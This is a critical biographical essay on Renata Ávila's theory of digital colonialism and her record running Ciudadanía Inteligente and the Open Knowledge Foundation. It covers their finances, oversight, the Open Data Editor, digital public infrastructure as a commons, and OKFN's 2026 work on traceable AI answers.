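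In 2020 Ávila took up a fellowship on race and technology at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. She also co-founded the A+ Alliance for Inclusive Algorithms, which works against automated systems that discriminate, especially against women. The fellowship and the alliance brought this concern into her writing. The *Sur* essay barely discusses it, while the 2022 paper has a section on it called "Patriarchy 2.0".

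Ávila based that paper on two imagined futures, one dystopian and one utopian. In the utopian one, the region has its own cables, a shared cloud and public platforms for schools, and rich countries pay inventors to put green technology in the public domain. She says every point is feasible for the region as a whole, which is too optimistic because the plan also needs the G20 countries to suspend trade disputes and the biggest polluters to help pay for it. She names the treaties as the greatest obstacle, ahead of money, weak regional institutions and a lack of political will.

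She based her hopes on a wave of left-wing election victories that she expected to last several years, though she wrote in the same paper that the region's digital policies rarely survive a change of government. In November 2023, Argentina elected Javier Milei, a free-market libertarian.

### AI and who decides

Artificial intelligence was part of her argument from the start. In *Sur*, she called user data the "basic raw material" for machine learning and saw it as the main reason companies wanted to connect the poor to the internet. She argued that the countries leading in AI were racing to be first, while everyone else supplied data and bought the results. In the Internet Health Report, she proposed publicly funded AI for the common good.

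In the dystopian half of the 2022 paper, governments use AI to monitor poor people who claim benefits, and the claimants have no effective way to challenge a mistake. Technology companies test new products on people in Latin America and take the region's data to train systems they sell worldwide. Some of the trade treaty clauses Ávila lists would stop a government from demanding a system's source code or auditing its decisions, so it might be unable to find out why a program had refused someone a pension. She argues that Latin America should not side with either the United States or China, and she borrows another writer's proposal for a new non-aligned movement.

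Ávila later joined a UN working group on data governance. In *Why I am dedicating time to the CSTD Working Group*, she explains that she joined to argue that the datasets and systems behind public life should be "open by design". Without public participation and accountability, she writes, they could entrench "exclusion, corruption and control". The group finished its work in November 2026.

Openness creates a problem for her theory, however, because if data is a raw material that powerful companies take, publishing it freely makes it easier for them to take. In 2022, when she was already running a foundation that exists to open up data, she regretted that poorer countries could not keep their data for their own benefit. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *A Call to Treat Open Knowledge as Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint initiative with the Wikimedia Foundation, describes aggressive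 scraping during the AI boom as an existential threat to open repositories.

Since 2024, Ávila's foundation and the Centre for Internet and Society at the CNRS, where she is an associate, have studied licences and forms of governance that could keep knowledge shareable without letting a few companies take most of the benefit. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *A shift in how knowledge is shared* (2026) announces a white paper from the project on governing digital public infrastructure as a commons, which Ávila wrote with Ramya Chandrasekhar, Melanie Dulong de Rosnay and Andrew Rens.

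Her book on digital colonialism does not seem to have been published. Her biography in *Sur* said in 2018 that she was writing it, as did Common Dreams when she was running Ciudadanía Inteligente. The bibliography of her 2022 paper lists her essays on the subject but no book. Tech Policy Press credits her with two co-authored books without naming them. One is presumably the 2017 WikiLeaks volume.

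## Leading Ciudadanía Inteligente and the Open Knowledge Foundation

In 2018 Ávila became executive director of Fundación Ciudadanía Inteligente, a non-profit in Santiago, Chile. From then on she had to pay salaries, satisfy funders and choose suppliers, which tested her ideas in the organisations she ran.

### Ciudadanía Inteligente

Ciudadanía Inteligente began work in 2009. It trains activists and builds websites that help people question election candidates, report wrongdoing and check whether governments keep their promises. Its annual report, *Memoria 2018* (2019), lists 22 staff in Chile and five in Brazil, and names both Ávila and her predecessor, Pablo Collada, as director in 2018. Her term ended in mid-2020 after two years, so she probably started around August 2018.

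The foundation's biggest project of 2018 was Me Representa, a site that matched Brazilian voters with candidates who worked on human rights. More than 400,000 people used it, and 23 of its candidates won seats in the October elections, though nobody can tell how many would have won without the site. In her letter introducing the report, Ávila wrote that the foundation's election work in Brazil had reached more than four million voters, about ten times the number who used the site. Staff must have planned much of the project before she arrived.

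Chileleaks is closer to Ávila's own history. It let people report bribery anonymously through a secure online mailbox, and the foundation signed agreements with nine Chilean media outlets to investigate the tips. This is closer to Snowden's method of going through journalists than to the full release of documents that she had defended in her 2017 book. The site drew 35,000 visits in its first ten days and received 29 reports of wrongdoing by the end of the year, but the annual report lists no investigation that resulted from those reports. In 2019 the foundation created a regional version, Latamleaks.

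The training projects reached fewer people but had clearer results. In 2018 the foundation taught 94 young activists in seven countries how to influence public policy, and they completed 26 local projects. In 2020 it offered a course on citizen participation to local governments in Mexico, Guatemala, El Salvador and Ecuador. Nineteen teams enrolled and twelve finished. Eleven municipalities then ran open consultations with residents, nine in Mexico and two in Ecuador, but none in Guatemala, Ávila's own country.

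Money was a problem throughout. Fundación Lealtad Chile, which assesses charities, reviewed Ciudadanía Inteligente in *Informe año de estudio 2018* (2019). It found that the organisation fully met six of nine standards of good practice but missed one requirement on planning and another on control of spending. The reviewers relied on documents Ciudadanía Inteligente supplied, and its accounts were unaudited. The organisation wanted to spread power in Latin America but depended almost entirely on money from outside the region. Its largest funder in 2018 was the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder, which provided 29 percent of its income. Foreign governments supplied another 41 percent.

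The foundation budgeted 651 million Chilean pesos in spending for 2019 but took in only 418 million (about $600,000). The pandemic followed, and Ciudadanía Inteligente's *Memoria 2020* (2021) describes a smaller team, a deficit and a transition committee that started work in April 2020, four months before Ávila left. It gives her last day as 31 July in one place and dates her departure to August in another, without explaining why she left. The finances and the committee suggest that the restructuring played a part, but she also took up the Stanford fellowship that year, and either could explain her departure.

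Her successor, Octavio del Favero, had worked under her. In its strategy for 2021 to 2023, Ciudadanía Inteligente conceded that it had made institutions more transparent and taught excluded groups to use them, but had not changed how those institutions basically worked. It compared politics to an electrical socket that accepts only one kind of plug, and its own tools to adaptors. The assessment covers a decade of work, of which Ávila led two years, but it applies to Me Representa and Chileleaks as much as to anything earlier.

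### The Open Knowledge Foundation in 2021

Ávila started at OKFN on 4 October 2021. She said in the Open Knowledge Foundation's announcement (2021) that "open data is just an enabler of the powerful" unless everyone is included and has the skills to use it. She wanted to expand open knowledge and also protect it from "data extractivism". She was applying her theory of digital colonialism to an organisation that had spent seventeen years persuading governments to publish data.

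Ávila took over a stable organisation without a clear direction. Two managers, Cassandra Woolford and Meg Foulkes, had run it for over a year without a chief executive. According to the Open Knowledge Foundation's *Board Meeting Minutes, October 2021* (2021), the foundation had enough money to last at least a year in the worst case. Ávila told the board that her strategy would focus on the foundation's international network and guard against "open washing", the practice of calling something open when it isn't. She also promised ways to measure performance and impact.

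OKFN's best-known product, CKAN, was already fifteen years old. It is free software for running an open data portal, a website where a government publishes its datasets. Each dataset has a page with a description, its publisher, its licence and the files themselves. People can search the catalogue, and programs can query it automatically. In an interview on OKFN's own blog (Pretti 2026, *Irina Bolychevsky*), board member Irina Bolychevsky says CKAN spread because it makes data cheaper to maintain and stimulates the economy through reuse. She helped build that success, so she is hardly neutral, but national governments do run their portals on CKAN.

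When Ávila took over OKFN, CKAN was already successful, and OKFN no longer ran the software's development alone. At her first board meeting, the directors noted that CKAN's outside stewards had not sent the documents the board needed to review progress. In May 2025 she was still asking the board to discuss CKAN's future.

### A wider network

The international turn is the easiest part of her 2021 plan to check. In 2024, OKFN recruited regional coordinators to work with its national chapters and find new partners, and it admitted a chapter in Ghana. Open Data Day, an annual week of local events, included 189 events in 57 countries in March 2025, three-quarters of them outside the rich world, according to the Open Knowledge Foundation's 2025 annual report. Thirty-six organisations received small grants to hold one.

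In June 2024 the Open Knowledge Foundation's board heard that raising money for Open Data Day was very difficult, that the number of grants was shrinking, and that the foundation was matching donors' contributions from its own funds.

### The Tech We Want

In 2024 Ávila brought the foundation's technical work under a common programme, The Tech We Want. She explained why in the Open Knowledge Foundation's *CEO Reflection Ahead of 2025* (2024). When the foundation began, she wrote, many people who came online already knew how to make things with computers, but now a few companies control most connected devices. She argued that the foundation should therefore promote technology that is "open, long-lasting, resilient and affordable" and good enough to solve people's problems.

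Ávila had admitted that public alternatives struggle to match the polish of commercial products, and at OKFN she responded by asking only that they be "good enough". According to the Open Knowledge Foundation's *Board Meeting Minutes, December 2024* (2024), some of its most successful projects used simple code that cost little to keep running. This approach is sensible for a small non-profit but less obviously suited to a health ministry, because hospital records remain complex even when the software is simple.

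### How the Open Data Editor works

The Open Data Editor, which OKFN launched in December 2024, is the main product of this approach. It is a free desktop program for people who work with spreadsheets but do not write code.

The editor builds on Frictionless Data, an OKFN set of open standards for describing tables. When someone loads a table, the program works out what each column should contain, such as dates or whole numbers, and flags cells that don't fit, such as one reading "unknown" in a housing charity's column of rents. It also catches blank rows and missing or repeated column names. The user corrects the errors and can publish the table with a description of its columns, so that other programs can read it. The checks cover only form, so they would not catch a rent entered as 5,000 instead of 500.

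In version 1.6, from 2025, OKFN added language models to help improve the data. They run offline on the user's own computer, so the table never goes to an outside company. A group that documents abuses could use them on a list of witnesses without having to trust a supplier's privacy policy. However, a model small enough for an ordinary laptop is much weaker than the best commercial ones. Someone else also has to train the model, but once the user has a copy, that supplier can neither see the data nor switch the tool off. This is the most direct application of Ávila's ideas about digital sovereignty in anything she has run.

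### Who uses it

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American funder of AI and data projects, paid for the editor's second phase. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *Board Meeting Minutes, February 2025* (2025) set out a plan to test the editor with ten organisations that had no experience of code or data work. OKFN chose the first group from Kenya, France, Croatia and Nepal, and the second from Cambodia, Mexico, Ghana, India and South Africa. The organisations used it on government records and on data about housing, air quality and arms spending. OKFN also trained people to teach data skills, and estimates that their courses reached 500 others.

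The editor has received some outside recognition. The Knight Center, a journalism training institute in Texas, published an article on how reporters use it. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body that promotes open technology for development, certified the editor as a digital public good, as it had CKAN. The certificate shows that the editor meets standards of openness, documentation and privacy, but doesn't measure how many people use it or whether their data improves. OKFN is close to the alliance, having co-chaired its expert group on privacy.

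The annual report does not give the number of regular users. Ávila told the board in May 2025 that downloads were rising, but the minutes include no figure. Most of the numbers OKFN publishes measure activity, such as 34 speakers from 19 countries at a summit in July 2025. These are weak substitutes for the measures of impact she promised in 2021. Counting errors in the pilot organisations' tables before and after would have taken little work and been much more useful.

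### Money and oversight

The Open Knowledge Foundation (OKFN) was financially comfortable in 2021, but its *Board Meeting Minutes, June 2024* (2024) state that it was losing money and that its model was "not sustainable" without core funding, which covers general costs rather than a single project or client. Ávila responded by selling more services. OKFN now builds data systems and provides training for the UN refugee agency, the Norwegian Refugee Council, the Central American Bank for Economic Integration and the World Food Programme, for which it took on a project in Ethiopia.

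This seems to have steadied the finances. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *Board Meeting Minutes, May 2025* (2025) record a smaller operating loss than a year earlier and enough money for the next year, though Woolford, the finance director, said the foundation was running "at a bare minimum". The outside auditor found no material doubt that the foundation could continue. The audit is the most independent assessment available of Ávila's management, but it covers only the accounts.

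The board provided limited oversight. Only two of the five directors attended the May 2025 meeting, too few to approve the accounts there. The vice-chair said the board needed to appraise Ávila's performance. The auditor suggested that declarations of interest should cover more of the directors' personal and business connections. Ávila proposed re-engaging the existing directors before recruiting new ones. Attendance had improved by December, when OKFN was planning a long-term funding strategy that included building a $1 million bank balance.

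### Leaving Google

OKFN itself ran on Google's office software, even though its chief executive warns governments about depending on American suppliers. The board discussed the risk in February 2025, including the concern that sanctions could shut down or freeze such services.

The Open Knowledge Foundation's *Board Meeting Minutes, December 2025* (2025) report that its move away from Google was delayed and that it now aimed to finish after the first quarter of 2026. OKFN was considering Proton, a Swiss provider of encrypted email and storage, or running its own email alongside Nextcloud, free software for storing and sharing files. Proton would be less intrusive than Google, but OKFN would still rely on an outside supplier. Running its own systems would give OKFN more control but require more maintenance. It also had to sort twenty years of files on Google Drive, which the minutes call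 "shameful".

OKFN does not appear to have announced that it has left. If a few dozen people who believe in digital sovereignty and can build software struggle this much to change their email, a ministry will find it far harder. The delay supports Ávila's claim that dependence is hard to escape, but it also suggests that her remedies are hard to carry out.

### Public systems as a commons

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means the basic shared systems on which public services run, such as digital identity, payments and data exchange. In 2024, when Brazil held the G20 presidency, Ávila, Chandrasekhar and two others wrote a policy brief on DPI for the think tanks that advise the G20. *Governing Digital Public Infrastructure as a Commons* warns that countries are adopting DPI quickly, often from abroad, while their citizens get no say in how the systems work. India, for example, had signed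 agreements to share its own systems with several governments.

The brief proposes governing these systems as a commons, a resource that a community shares and manages under its own rules. It draws on Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who won a Nobel prize for showing that communities can manage shared resources without privatising them or handing them to the state. The successful communities had clear membership, monitoring, penalties that increased with repeated offences, and ways to settle disputes.

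For a digital identity system, the brief's principles would require open-source software, royalty-free standards, and regular public audits of the system's social, economic and environmental effects. Suppliers could not get privileged access to the data. Citizens would take part in decisions, and an independent body would settle disputes. People without internet access could complain in person or by telephone. Officials would need both the legal authority and the technical means to overrule an automated decision that caused an injustice. Requiring both is sensible, because a clerk with the authority to restore someone's pension still can't do it if the software doesn't allow it.

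Ávila and her colleagues acknowledge that spreading decisions among many groups can cause trouble in large and varied populations. They also note that companies sometimes oppose commons, while others take from them without giving anything back. A licence can require companies to share their improvements, as the Linux licence does, but Ávila and her colleagues accept that licences alone will not be enough and that the state must make companies contribute.

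A harder problem is that the commons the brief uses as models are voluntary. A programmer who dislikes a decision about Linux can copy the code and start a rival version, and a Wikipedia editor can stop editing. Nobody can opt out of a national identity system this way, and a state can't expel a citizen who breaks its rules. The brief's closest examples, Indian health-data projects that include a local library of traditional knowledge, don't show that millions of people can jointly govern a compulsory system. Pix, by contrast, succeeded under a central bank's control.

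The paper called for the G20 to fund pilots comparing different ways of governing these systems, which is the right request given how little evidence there is. By February 2025, Ávila had told her board that the idea had gained interest, but OKFN still had to work out how to apply it.

### The UN and Guatemala

In 2025 Ávila was appointed as an expert to the UN working group on data governance and co-led its work on interoperability, the ability of different systems to exchange and use each other's data. OKFN says she used the position to argue against data monopolies. Interoperability fits that argument because a government can leave a supplier if it can move its records to another system. OKFN's account doesn't show how far she changed what other members wanted.

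Her other official connection took her back to Guatemala. Under a 2025 agreement with President Bernardo Arévalo's government, OKFN coordinates projects, trains public servants in open data and helps to develop digital public infrastructure. OKFN had told its board in December 2024 that it was signing two such agreements with governments, as frameworks for exchanging knowledge that might lead to paid work. It has so far reported no results from the Guatemalan agreement, such as datasets published or officials trained.

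The World Economic Forum's biography of Ávila lists her as a board member of the Common Action Forum and the Digital Future Society, and as an adviser to Cities for Digital Rights and the Mexican and Central American office of Article 19, a free-expression group. Apart from her job title, the biography dates from around 2020, so she may have left any of these roles.

### AI in 2026

OKFN began working with AI cautiously. In December 2024 its board heard that the organisation had enough staff for only a few simple experiments. A new McGovern grant then paid for a larger programme in 2026, with teaching materials in four languages.

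OKFN teaches partly through AI Learning Labs, in which it works with an organisation on a real decision about AI instead of giving it a standard course. In the UK Data Service interview *How can open principles become open practice?* (Little and Tsika), Ávila said she was "always suspicious of anyone who claims authority on the topic". She called the labs experimental, with four pilots to find out whether the method could grow. The interview is undated but must come from around the start of 2026, since the pilots were still ahead. It names her as chief executive. The UK Data Service uses CKAN and let OKFN's staff describe their own work, so the interview is not an evaluation.

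One project dealt with AI answers about public data. A chatbot that relies only on its training can give a wrong unemployment rate without a source. If it searches an open data portal first, it can link its answer to the dataset it used so that readers can check it. *Traceable AI Answers for Public Data* (Thaimai, 2026) reports on the project's closing event, which demonstrated AI connected to such portals. OKFN published its method in September as a guide, "Connecting AI to Government Data", and *New Field Guide* (Open Knowledge Foundation, 2026) invites others to test it. In a second guide, published on 2 December for documentation centres, OKFN also stresses reliable search and strong links between answers and original sources.

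This is a good use of OKFN's position, even though people may not follow the links and a model can still misread the right table. It gives the dull work of describing datasets properly a new purpose. Ávila made the same point to her board in 2025, when she complained of "AI populism" among governments that wanted AI before they had their data in order.

In September, OKFN also arranged to use AI that runs on renewable power from a company called GreenPT. In November, it led sessions at the Digital Public Goods Alliance's annual meeting in Paris, on subjects including attribution and open-source AI.

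Its largest request came on 30 November, when the Open Knowledge Foundation and the Wikimedia Foundation called for governments and others to understand and invest in open knowledge systems as "critical digital infrastructure". The comparison is with systems like power grids, which a country pays to maintain because so much else fails without them. OKFN has an interest in this investment because it went for years without enough core funding, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Public funding also tends to bring government control. In her own brief on DPI, Ávila warns that states can be slow and that private interests can capture them, so an open archive that depends on government grants would need some protection from the government that funds it.
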